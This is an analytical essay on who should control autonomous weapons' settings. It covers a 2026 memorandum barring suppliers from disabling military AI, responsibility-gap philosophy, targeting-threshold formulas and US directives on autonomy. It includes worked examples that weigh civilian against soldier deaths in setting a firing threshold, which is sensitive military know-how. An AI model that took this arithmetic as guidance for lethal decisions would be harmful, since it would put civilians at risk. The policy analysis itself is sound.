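While the lawsuits continued, the president set a general rule in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, and that no one can disable, degrade, or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also orders a new directive on autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reports that the memorandum allows a waiver for Claude Mythos, a newer Anthropic model in use at the National Security Agency.

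The rule's scope is unclear. A remote kill switch plainly breaks the rule. A refusal that the supplier trained into the model and disclosed before the sale is harder to classify, because the government arguably approved it by buying the model. The memorandum's wording may allow approval only for modifications, whereas the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also allows it for disabling and degrading.

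The case for the rule is strongest during an engagement, because a ship's captain cannot plan a defence around software that a company might switch off, or that an enemy could switch off after breaking into the company. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California ruling underestimated the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Another argument for the rule is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

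However, a supplier often knows a system's faults best. Suppose it discovers late at night that an update makes the software mistake descending jets for missiles. If it can disable the function remotely, it can prevent a shootdown within minutes. Under the memorandum, it must first reach an official with the authority to approve the change, who may not be available. The government could solve much of this problem by keeping such an official on duty and requiring suppliers to report dangerous faults at once.

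Another objection is that the rule removes an outside check on the government. A company that accepts all lawful uses must rely on the government's view of what is lawful, at least until a court decides. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. But letting a company refuse some lawful uses would give it a say in military policy, and another firm might use that power to protect its profits or a foreign customer.

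The rule therefore seems right for secret or remote interference with a system in use. It is much harder to justify applying it to limits that a supplier discloses before the sale, since the government can test those limits and buy something else if it dislikes them.

### Who should hold the key

Each of these limits has a key, in the sense that somebody can remove it or nobody can.

| Who holds the key | Example | What this prevents | What it still permits |
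|---|---|---|---|
| The designer, until delivery | Steel stops, a hard-coded refusal to attack a red cross | Removal by anyone in the field | Wrong refusals that no user can correct |
| The supplier, after delivery | A geofence that the firm can update | Uses the firm has ruled out, and known faults | Interference during a war, by the firm or by hackers |
| The state | Government approval for every change | Interference by a company | Unlawful attacks that the state itself wants |
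| The commander | The two-person override | A crime or mistake by one operator | A crime or mistake that two people agree on |

Arkin and colleagues let one person stop an attack but require two people to authorise a forbidden one. This asymmetry suits most weapons used for discretionary attacks, but not missile defence, where wrongly stopping the system may lead to the loss of the ship it protects.

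Keys held within the armed forces offer little protection against a government that wants to break the law, because it can order the keyholders to turn them. A refusal built in by the designer or a supplier's terms may stop the government, but usually only until it finds another product. Hegseth told Anthropic at a February meeting that the department had many other suppliers, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

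## The moral case for fixed and for adjustable settings

The debate about who should make a machine's moral choices began with self-driving cars. An ethics setting determines such a choice, for example whether a car should protect its passenger or the larger number of people in its path. The setting is customisable if the owner can change it and mandatory otherwise.

### Two cars and a wall

*Here's a Terrible Idea* (Lin, 2014) was an early attack on customisable settings. Lin imagined a car that takes control from its driver and swerves, saving several people but killing one. A human driver in that position has time only to react by reflex, but an owner who chose the setting beforehand has made a decision, and the victim's family can demand a justification for it.

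In 2017 Gogoll and Müller gave a different argument for mandatory settings. They argued that everyone would be safer if all cars had to minimise deaths, even though people seem unwilling to use a car that might sacrifice them. Suppose Ana and Ben each own a car that faces one emergency. The car can steer into a wall, with a 1 per cent risk of killing its own passenger, or carry on towards the other owner's car, with a 3 per cent risk of killing the passenger in that car. The table gives each owner's total risk of death.

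| | Ben's car minimises total harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car minimises total harm | Ana 1%, Ben 1% | Ana 4%, Ben 0% |
| Ana's car protects Ana | Ana 0%, Ben 4% | Ana 3%, Ben 3% |

Ana lowers her own risk by one percentage point if her car protects her, whatever Ben chooses, and the same is true for Ben. But if both act on this, each has a 3 per cent risk instead of 1 per cent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither owner can avoid this outcome alone, but a mandatory setting gives both the lower risk.

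The argument works because Ana and Ben endanger each other equally. It applies less well to pedestrians, who have no car to set and nothing to offer owners in return for restraint. A rule that minimises deaths also favours full cars over those with one passenger, and Gogoll and Müller considered whether people might start sharing lifts for safety.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether mandatory or customisable. Germany took the lead in regulating self-driving cars with a 2021 act, but in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) refers to its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

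### The case for customisable settings

In *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (2020), Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja defend letting users choose the settings, and apply their arguments to weapons as well as cars. They argue that engineers can make failures rarer but cannot eliminate them, and that when a crash is unavoidable, the car has to sacrifice something. Unless people have decided beforehand what to protect, the outcome depends on an algorithm that nobody designed for the purpose, and may look random. The three therefore conclude that people should program their priorities into the machine.

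This is a good reason to have ethics settings, but it supports mandatory ones just as well. Soltanzadeh and colleagues defend user choice by appealing to autonomy, which they understand as a person's authority over decisions that matter to their own life. They argue that respecting autonomy is valuable in itself, so a customisable setting preserves something of value however the owner sets it, even if the car crashes. They would still let regulators forbid some choices, such as a setting that discriminates by race or gender.

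The autonomy argument mostly fails for weapons. A driver who sets her car to protect other people first is risking her own life, but an officer who sets the threshold on an automatic gun is mainly deciding about others, including soldiers under the officer's command, allied pilots and people who live nearby. The officer's authority comes from the state, which delegates it for a purpose and can limit it. Removing the setting may be unwise, but it does not wrong the officer the way taking over a private decision would. The argument has a weakness even for cars, because the owner's setting also affects pedestrians, who are entitled to make decisions about their own lives too.

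Soltanzadeh and colleagues have a better military argument, which does not depend on the officer's autonomy. The law of war allows soldiers to use lethal force against enemy fighters as a first resort. But if they could disable an enemy at no additional risk to their own side, killing him may be lawful but wrong. A commander could program a weapon to follow this stricter moral standard, such as by making a sentry gun fire at a truck's engine before its cab.

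The condition of no additional risk will rarely hold exactly. If stopping the engine takes three seconds longer, a truck travelling at 36 kilometres an hour gets 30 metres closer to the gate. But that risk is easier to accept with a remote gun than with a guard standing at the barrier, and a commander can judge whether 30 metres matters on a particular day. This justifies letting commanders make the setting stricter than the law, but not looser.

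### Moral choices inside a threshold

Many ethics settings on weapons look purely technical. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use a standard formula for how much evidence a machine should require before it labels an object a target:

*required evidence = (share of non-targets ÷ share of targets) × (cost of a wrong attack ÷ cost of a missed target)*

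With a threshold of 10, the machine should label an object a target only when its sensor reading is at least ten times as likely to come from a target as from something else. In Douer and Meyer's example, there are four non-targets for every target and a wrong attack is two-thirds as bad as a missed target, so the threshold is 4 × ⅔, or about 2.7. If a wrong attack were ten times as bad as a missed target, the threshold would be 40.

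The proportion of targets to non-targets is a fact about the surroundings, which the user probably knows better than the designer. Weighing the harm of attacking a non-target against the harm of missing a target is a moral judgement. Any program that sorts objects into targets and non-targets has a threshold, and every threshold implies some weighting of these harms, even if the programmer never thought about them. A weapon of this kind therefore cannot avoid having an ethics setting, although *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* recommends that cars have none.

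Units under threat have reason to set the threshold for firing low. Suppose an automatic gun guards a checkpoint through which 10,000 vehicles pass, 10 of them carrying bombs. With a high threshold, the gun stops 8 of the bombers and fires on 5 innocent vehicles. With a lower one, it stops 9 bombers and fires on 50 innocent vehicles. If each bomb would kill three soldiers and each mistaken attack kills two civilians, the lower threshold saves 3 soldiers and kills 90 more civilians. Only someone who valued a soldier's life at least 30 times as much as a civilian's could defend that choice. But the soldiers at the checkpoint will see the bomb that got through, and they may think of lowering the threshold as merely making the gun more sensitive.

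Units can shift risk onto allies too, and Gogoll and Müller's argument does apply there. Each of two neighbouring air defence batteries may be slightly safer if it fires early, whatever the other does. But if both fire early, they may shoot down or drive away the friendly aircraft that protect them, leaving both worse off. A commander can require both to use the stricter threshold. The crews must then use that setting, but the commander can change it. Private car owners have no equivalent arrangement.

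The same argument does not apply to civilians, because the batteries do not depend on civilians to show restraint in return. All the units in a region could agree on a setting that puts most of the risk on a nearby village, and each unit would be safer. The reason for a mandatory limit here is that the villagers have no say in the setting. Somebody who does not benefit from shifting the risk should therefore decide how much of it the units may shift onto the village.

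Sparrow, a philosopher, argues that designing a safe unmanned military system requires ethical decisions as well as engineering. He counts enemy non-combatants among the people such a system must not needlessly endanger. He also points out that robots can endanger friendly soldiers, for example when a commander sends them to recover an expensive drone. If a crew sets its drone to land rather than self-destruct when the radio link fails, infantry may have to go and recover it.

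### The responsibility gap

Finally, Soltanzadeh and colleagues argue that settings make it easier to say who is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying problem, the responsibility gap, in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can foresee and control what it does. A machine that learns may behave in ways neither could have foreseen, so it seems unfair to blame them.

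Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, there may be nobody to hold responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make such mistakes, the commander did not choose the victims, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. He concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for their deaths. Some philosophers, including Galliott, have replied that the military chain of command already assigns that responsibility.

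The 2020 argument for settings runs as follows:

1. It makes sense to look for someone responsible only when a harm matters morally and people could have controlled it.
2. A responsibility gap exists when a harm meets this test but nobody can fairly answer for it. Soltanzadeh and colleagues imagine a society that reasonably decides lightning is too rare to make builders install lightning rods. Lightning then kills people in an unprotected building. A rod would have saved them, but neither the builders nor the lawmakers did anything wrong.
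3. Ethics settings give people control over outcomes that would otherwise depend on unpredictable algorithms.
4. With control come duties. The manufacturer becomes responsible for providing the setting, and the operator or commander for choosing it.

The argument works when the person who chooses the setting can foresee its effects. A commander who picks the looser threshold at the checkpoint, knowing the figures, is responsible for the additional civilian deaths. But Soltanzadeh and colleagues make commanders responsible only for the *intended* effects of their settings, and the responsibility gap mainly concerns effects that nobody intended. Nobody who prepared the Patriot battery in 2003 intended it to treat a Tornado as a missile.

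A mandatory setting can also narrow the responsibility gap, since whoever chose it can answer for it. The argument therefore favours deliberate choices over accidental ones, whether users or designers make them. Too many settings could even widen the gap. If two officers each changed a harmless-looking switch and the combination caused damage, both could truthfully say that their own change alone would have caused none.

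### Tracing a harm to one person

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for keeping a machine under human control. Under the "tracking" condition, the machine must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the "tracing" condition, its actions must always be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the machine can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

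A weapon can fail the tracing condition when knowledge of the weapon and acceptance of responsibility for it are split between designer and user. This can happen if a manufacturer keeps a known fault from the commander, which Devitt says designers must not do. Adding an operator who presses a button when a light comes on would not help, because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress, a person can be in the loop, and even cause the attack, without having enough information to control it.

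Nobody should control a setting whose effects they cannot understand. When the manufacturer understands a fault but the commander chooses the setting, the manufacturer can explain the fault in terms the commander can use to make that choice. If the effects are too complicated for that, the designer should make the behaviour non-adjustable and accept responsibility for it.

The tracking condition is harder to defend. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, gives the example of an office thermostat that cannot detect that a visitor with a medical condition needs a warmer room. If the visitor falls ill, Wood argues, the person who set the thermostat was in control of it and was merely forgetful. This objection does not affect the tracing condition, because that person understood the thermostat and can take the blame.

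### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer try to put a number on how much the operator contributes to the outcome. For a weapon that labels objects and leaves the final decision to a person, their formula is:

*operator's share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)*

Z is whether the weapon attacks, and Y is the machine's label. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when two outcomes are equally likely. It is calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding the results, and changing the sign. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the attack that remains once the label is known. The share is 0 if the operator always follows the label, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the label has no bearing on what the operator does.

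Suppose a machine labels 20 of 100 objects as targets. The operator approves attacks on 18 of them and never attacks the other 80.

- Without the labels, the chance that the weapon attacks an object is 18 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.68.
- With the labels, only the 20 objects labelled as targets leave any doubt. The operator approves nine in ten, which gives an entropy of 0.47. These are a fifth of all objects, so the average is about 0.094.
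- The operator's share is 0.094 ÷ 0.68, or about 14 per cent.

If the operator approved only 10 of the 20 attacks, the share would rise to 43 per cent. But an operator who decided each of the 20 by tossing a coin would, on average, get the same result. The formula measures influence on the outcome, which Douer and Meyer call causal responsibility, so it cannot distinguish careful judgement from arbitrary interference.

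Douer and Meyer calculated an ideally rational operator's share of responsibility for the outcome when a fifth of the objects are targets. The share fell below 20 per cent once the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and below 10 per cent when it was three times as good. They conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. The operator may take the blame for an outcome that they hardly affected. Sparrow adds that operators may suffer most psychologically when they wrongly believe they could have changed an outcome.

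When the machine was three times as good, the share could still reach 40 to 50 per cent if the operator's and the machine's thresholds differed more than tenfold. The operator then had good reason to reject many of the machine's labels, because the designer had weighed the harm of mistakes differently.

It follows that letting users adjust a weapon can lower the operator's share, even though it gives people more influence over whom the weapon attacks. If users set the machine's threshold to match their own values, the operator will agree with it more often, and the formula counts the setting as part of the machine. A low score therefore shows that the operator's decision in the moment adds little, but people may still be controlling the weapon through its settings.

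The model also assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of its advice, which the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt. It leaves out time as well, so a system that needs approval to fire can get the same score as one that fires unless vetoed, although only the second fires when the operator fails to respond.

### Taking the blame in advance

In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard proposed another answer to the responsibility gap, which they call a "moral gambit". The people who design, develop and use an autonomous weapon accept moral responsibility beforehand for whatever it does, including things nobody could have predicted. They do so as individuals, not as representatives of an army or firm, and the choice must be voluntary, so the army cannot order an officer to make it. The army must also give them a thorough understanding of the weapon, set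 up independent checks, and have a procedure for correcting mistakes.

The gambit would meet the tracing condition, since it requires the same people to understand the risks and accept the blame. But Taddeo and Blanchard allow it only for weapons that are not meant to kill or permanently injure anyone. With a lethal weapon, an officer would be gambling with other people's lives, and being willing to take the blame does not justify that. The proposal therefore leaves out the weapons that worried Sparrow most. The boundary between lethal and non-lethal weapons is also uncertain, because it depends on the purpose of the attack. A weapon sent to destroy a radar could count as non-lethal even though it may kill the radar's crew.

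Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armed forces would punish officers who had accepted responsibility for a robot's actions. Accepting responsibility means little if an officer expects no consequences. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Chomanski cites an Amnesty International report that found that American commanders decide whether such cases go to trial, even when their own judgement might be in question.

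This criticism applies well beyond the gambit. People chose the target in Kabul, so no one could blame an autonomous machine, yet nobody was punished. Settings, records and signatures can show who made a decision, but an institution can still choose not to act on that information.

Chomanski fears that officers would become too cautious if armies did enforce responsibility. He compares them with American drug regulators, who get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. In the early 1980s, a supervisor agreed that a new form of insulin was safe and effective but refused to approve it after only four months, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer may likewise leave a defensive system switched off even if it would save ten people for every one it harmed by mistake.

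Chomanski does not think this is reason enough to abandon the gambit. An army could reduce the problem by also investigating harm caused by holding back. A mandatory setting would help too, because nobody can reasonably blame an officer for a setting the officer could not change. The blame would move to the people who chose the setting, who have more time to weigh both kinds of mistake.

### Extending a person's will

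Wood thinks the responsibility gap is much smaller than Sparrow and others fear. His position resembles the Dutch one, that people can control a weapon through the rules it follows, but he stresses that they must also understand the weapon. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out, and argues that the policy loop is what matters for control.

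Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors, which can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night when farmers are unlikely to be driving. The user can require all the sensors to agree, or switch off the seismic sensor on soft ground, where a passing tank hardly shakes the soil. When the weapon then destroys a tank, it is carrying out the user's decision, which is why Wood calls it a "will-extending" system.

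A "will-offloading" system leads people to rely on its output instead of their own judgement. Wood's main examples are programs that recommend targets but never fire. The operator makes the final decision but may defer to the recommendation, as the reviewers of Lavender's target lists reportedly did. Because of this deference, a weapon without an operator can be under better control than one whose operator approves every attack.

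Wood compares his anti-tank weapon to a grenade, which the thrower controls without knowing where each fragment will go. But a grenade explodes within seconds, so the comparison is much weaker for a weapon that can search for hours, such as the Harpy. Wood accepts that such weapons need narrow limits on place and time, and his argument excludes weapons that keep learning during a mission. He also assumes that their users are trying to obey the law.

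Whether a weapon's behaviour reflects the commander's decision or the designer's depends on how the commander uses it as well as on its design. A commander who accepts the factory settings without reading them has left the decision to the designer, even if every setting is adjustable. Fixed behaviour can also reflect a commander's decision, as when an officer chooses a missile with a maximum range of five kilometres because it cannot reach a town eight kilometres away.

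### Which settings to fix

These arguments support fixing some settings and leaving others adjustable, sometimes when both help determine the same threshold. At the checkpoint, the unit should be able to enter how common bombers are, but not how many civilian lives are worth risking to save a soldier. The state should set a maximum for that number before it deploys the gun, and the designer should build the gun so that the unit cannot exceed it. A commander could then demand more restraint than the maximum requires, as Soltanzadeh and colleagues propose.

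Settings that shift risk between friendly units should be controlled by a commander responsible for all of them. A battery commander has good reason to protect the battery, but a commander who is also responsible for the pilots has to consider both. That commander should be able to change the threshold as the threat changes, since a permanent setting would solve the prisoner's dilemma only for the conditions its designer expected.

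The rule that users may only make a weapon more restrained is harder to apply to missile defence, because a stricter threshold for firing may let a missile through. Designers should therefore limit the setting in both directions, and a commander who wants to go beyond either limit should need approval from someone responsible both for the people a missile could hit and for those the defence system could hit by mistake.

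## What law and policy require of designers and users

Existing law assigns some of these duties, although its drafters were thinking mainly of weapons that a person aims. The most important treaty is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never joined it, but American policy contains similar duties.

### Legal review and precautions

When a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 of the protocol requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, not the manufacturer, although the state's lawyers depend heavily on what the manufacturer tells them.

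An adjustable weapon is harder to review because its settings may make it lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Suppose the gun at the camp gate could guard a zone extending 1,500 metres instead of 150, and the army also wants to use it at a camp 800 metres from a village. The reviewers could require the designer to cap the range at 150 metres, or they could approve the gun on condition that commanders keep the zone short near houses. The condition preserves a useful range for a camp in the desert, but it works only if every commander knows and obeys it.

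Article 57 applies later, to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as possible. They may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Armed forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

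"Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, so a ship's weapon operator with three seconds to decide may be required to check very little. But the ship's captain may have had the whole previous day to study the civil air routes overhead. Short warning times therefore shift much of the duty to the people who prepare the weapon. The duty also shifts to them when nobody can recall a weapon after launch, as with the Harpy.

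### Can a programmer decide on an attack?

If a weapon selects its own targets, the programmer who wrote its classification rule has arguably helped to plan every attack that follows. The word "plan" is broad enough to allow this reading, which would place a legal duty on the people who understand the rule best. The engineers who gave Patriot a definition meant to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide would have had to consider what else might fit it.

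One argument against treating programmers as people who decide on an attack is that Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary. A programmer who writes a rule ten years before a war does not know the enemy, the place or the date, and so cannot weigh the harm to a village against the military value of destroying a bridge. Commanders might also check less carefully if the law treated the programmer as having already decided. And an enemy could argue that civilian programmers were taking a direct part in the fighting, which would remove their legal protection from attack.

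These objections are strong for most programmers, but not all. An engineer who loads the radar signatures of one enemy battery into a loitering munition at a forward base the night before a raid knows the target, the area and the date. That engineer is planning an attack in the ordinary sense of the word, and so is a sailor who writes an Aegis doctrine statement for a particular strait. Whether Article 57 applies should depend on how closely someone's programming is tied to a particular attack, not on that person's job title.

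Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person normally has to act with intent and knowledge to be criminally liable. A person intends harm if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A programmer who secretly made a weapon treat ambulances as targets could meet this standard, but failing to take precautions, for example by carelessly leaving a fault in the code, would not be enough.

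Liability is harder to judge when the programmer knows the software's error rate. Suppose a programmer knows that the software wrongly labels 5 per cent of harmless objects as hostile, and that the army will let it fire on whatever it labels hostile. Any one harmless vehicle will probably be safe, but if the weapon encounters 1,000 of them, it will attack about 50. A prosecutor could argue that the programmer knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the programmer did not choose where to use the weapon, and that the army could have sent it to a desert with no harmless vehicles. The defence has the better argument unless the programmer knew where the army intended to use the weapon.

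A prosecutor could also try to convict the programmer as an accomplice, but the court's statute generally requires an accomplice to have helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Commanders can be liable for crimes they should have known about and failed to prevent, but only if people under their command committed them, and a machine cannot commit a crime. The law therefore has its own responsibility gap. The gap is limited because the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty.

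The Pentagon holds the operator and the chain of command responsible for lawful use, not the software, an official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A separate rule for the people who write the software took effect in September 2026. Development teams stay fully accountable for code that AI has written or changed, and a person must approve any such change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which AI models and important datasets they used. This makes them accountable to an employer or customer, not liable for war crimes, but the records could help investigators trace a bad rule in the software to its source.

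### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop.

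The official who spoke to NOTUS repeated this confusion, saying that, according to the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. But the 2023 text explains how to get approval for a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. The official may have been describing how American forces operate, but the directive does not require a human in the loop.

The directive binds the department's own organisations. It reaches private firms only through the requirements and contracts that those organisations write.

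| What the directive requires | Who mainly has to act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that leave room for appropriate human judgment | Designer | Development |
| A screen that shows what the system will do and what the operator must do | Designer | Development |
| Realistic tests, with more tests after changes | Designer and the department's testers | Before and after delivery |
| Engagements that stay within the intended time and area | Designer builds the limit, user chooses it | Development and mission planning |
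| Training that covers the weapon's limitations | The armed service | Before use |
| Use consistent with the weapon's design, tests and approval | Commander | Mission planning and engagement |
| Care, and obedience to the laws of war and rules of engagement | Commander and operator | Mission planning and engagement |

The rule on time and area requires a weapon to complete its engagements within limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it may continue only while it can keep within the limits. A commander who sets a limit of 24 hours and 500 kilometres complies with the wording as fully as one who sets ten minutes and 2 kilometres.

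The directive's requirement for a clear screen addresses the kind of mistake that destroyed the American F-18 in 2003. A screen that met it would have shown the officer who ordered the launchers into ready status what the system would do next. But it would not have helped if he had given the order by radio without looking at a screen, so the crew's procedures would have needed to include the same warning.

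### Different rules for missile defence

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before armed forces receive them. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment, not people, as targets. An exempt weapon may protect a deployed drone. It may also protect a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle, but only in local defence against attacks that leave very little time to respond or come in very large numbers. The rules on testing, training and screens still apply.

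The Phalanx fits this exemption well, but a gun that chose people as targets would not, even if it guarded the same ship. An interceptor in orbit is harder to classify, because it is not local in the ordinary sense but the exemption includes networked defences located away from the base they protect. If the interceptor attacked ballistic missiles in the boost phase, the 1987 law on human decisions would apply whether or not the exemption did.

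*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policies, defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that operators can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a gun needs six seconds from detection to firing, operators may not have time to prevent its first mistake, though they could still prevent a second. Whether the gun meets the definition depends on how much damage the first mistake does, which makes it doubtful that a weapon that may hit a jet with two people on board would qualify.

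### When a setting changes the rules

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are also exempt from the senior review. They attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In AGORA's text, a particular formation of tanks is an example of such a group, but a model of tank is too general. A CBU-105 aimed at one column would therefore count as semi-autonomous. A Harpy that searches for any radar on certain frequencies would count as autonomous, because its user has chosen only a class of targets.

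The user's procedures can also affect how the directive classifies a weapon. A missile that locks onto a target after launch is semi-autonomous if those procedures make it as likely as possible that the missile will find only the selected target. It may qualify when a crew fires it at a ship whose position is two minutes old. If the position is two hours old, the missile may have to search among dozens of ships, and the commander may then be using it as an autonomous weapon even though its design hasn't changed. The directive covers this case by forbidding commanders to use or modify weapons in ways that fall outside the exemptions without specific approval.

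It is less clear when a new setting amounts to a new weapon. An approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Lowering a missile-defence weapon's minimum target speed from 320 to 310 metres a second does not require a review. Lowering it to 80 so that the weapon also attacks slow drones probably does, because this adds a new kind of target and perhaps light aircraft too.

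Adjustable settings can also complicate testing. After the first operational tests, the Pentagon's head of testing can order more for every new or revised "operating state", which the directive defines as a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status. On a literal reading, ten two-position switches could create 1,024 such states. The head of testing can decide which of them matter, but the latest Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

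Commanders have to use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing, so they need to know which combinations of settings the testers tried. The settings screen could mark the tested combinations so that commanders would know when they were choosing an untested one.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the revised directive's added design constraints and review requirements but criticised its key terms as ambiguous. Some vagueness is useful, since one definition of "appropriate" judgment could hardly suit both a Phalanx and a Reaper, but the Pentagon could have defined the term separately for each kind of weapon.

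### The overdue update

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, which also contains the rule on suppliers, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Officials were still working on it later in September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 rules still seem to be in force.

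The White House wants the new version of the directive to support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The systems must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor what they do and take corrective action. The order to update the directive does not mention human judgment, so the Pentagon could keep or weaken the present requirement for it. The memorandum requires an annual review of the directive, which CSIS notes has never had a fixed revision cycle. Annual changes would let the rules keep up with the technology, but the requirements for a weapon that takes eight years to develop might change every year.

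In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. In November, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy of the memo.

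Ten days may be enough to review a jammer or a simple gun. For a weapon with many settings, that depends on what counts as the necessary information. The deadline does little harm if the lawyers can refuse to start until they know which settings the testers tried, but if they have to start with only a brochure, they may approve a weapon without knowing how its users will set it.

There is some evidence that the Pentagon does not always follow its guidelines. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who were developing AI weapons and tools. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says four of them reported that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor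 their system continuously after deployment, so they could not count on hearing about its mistakes. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

### Doctrine, Congress and a new command

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a doctrine on how commanders and their staffs should select targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For firing a weapon, this would be a change from semi-automatic to automatic mode. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but that relying on AI creates serious moral and legal dilemmas.

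The chapter describes an expected future and does not order anyone to switch modes. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that humans remain in the loop for critical decisions. Doctrine can still affect design, since a firm that expects its customer to want monitoring may spend little on a good approval screen. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

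Liang reports that a defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would legally require appropriate human judgment. Designers would have to provide a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a fail-safe mechanism for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate's language would survive.

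The records would be the most useful part, because they could show whether the designer's rule, a setting or the operator caused a mistake. A manual fallback is less useful for missile defence, because if the computer fails while four missiles are approaching, an operator with three seconds for each cannot do the computer's work by hand.

Hegseth also wants a single command to lead the use of drones and other autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is meant to begin operating on 1 October 2027 and that creating it requires authority from Congress. But according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law, though some of its planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation.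 Support in Congress looked weak in early December, Defense Daily reported in *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

The command could change who influences the design, though it would not by itself change who may approve an attack. Its planning office is to test a way of buying weapons that connects operators directly with developers and manufacturers. Patriot's crews could have benefited from such a connection. The Senate committee's version would also give the command authority over operational testing. A command under pressure to field drones quickly might then judge whether its own drones were ready, which is a good reason to keep an independent tester.

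### The talks in Geneva

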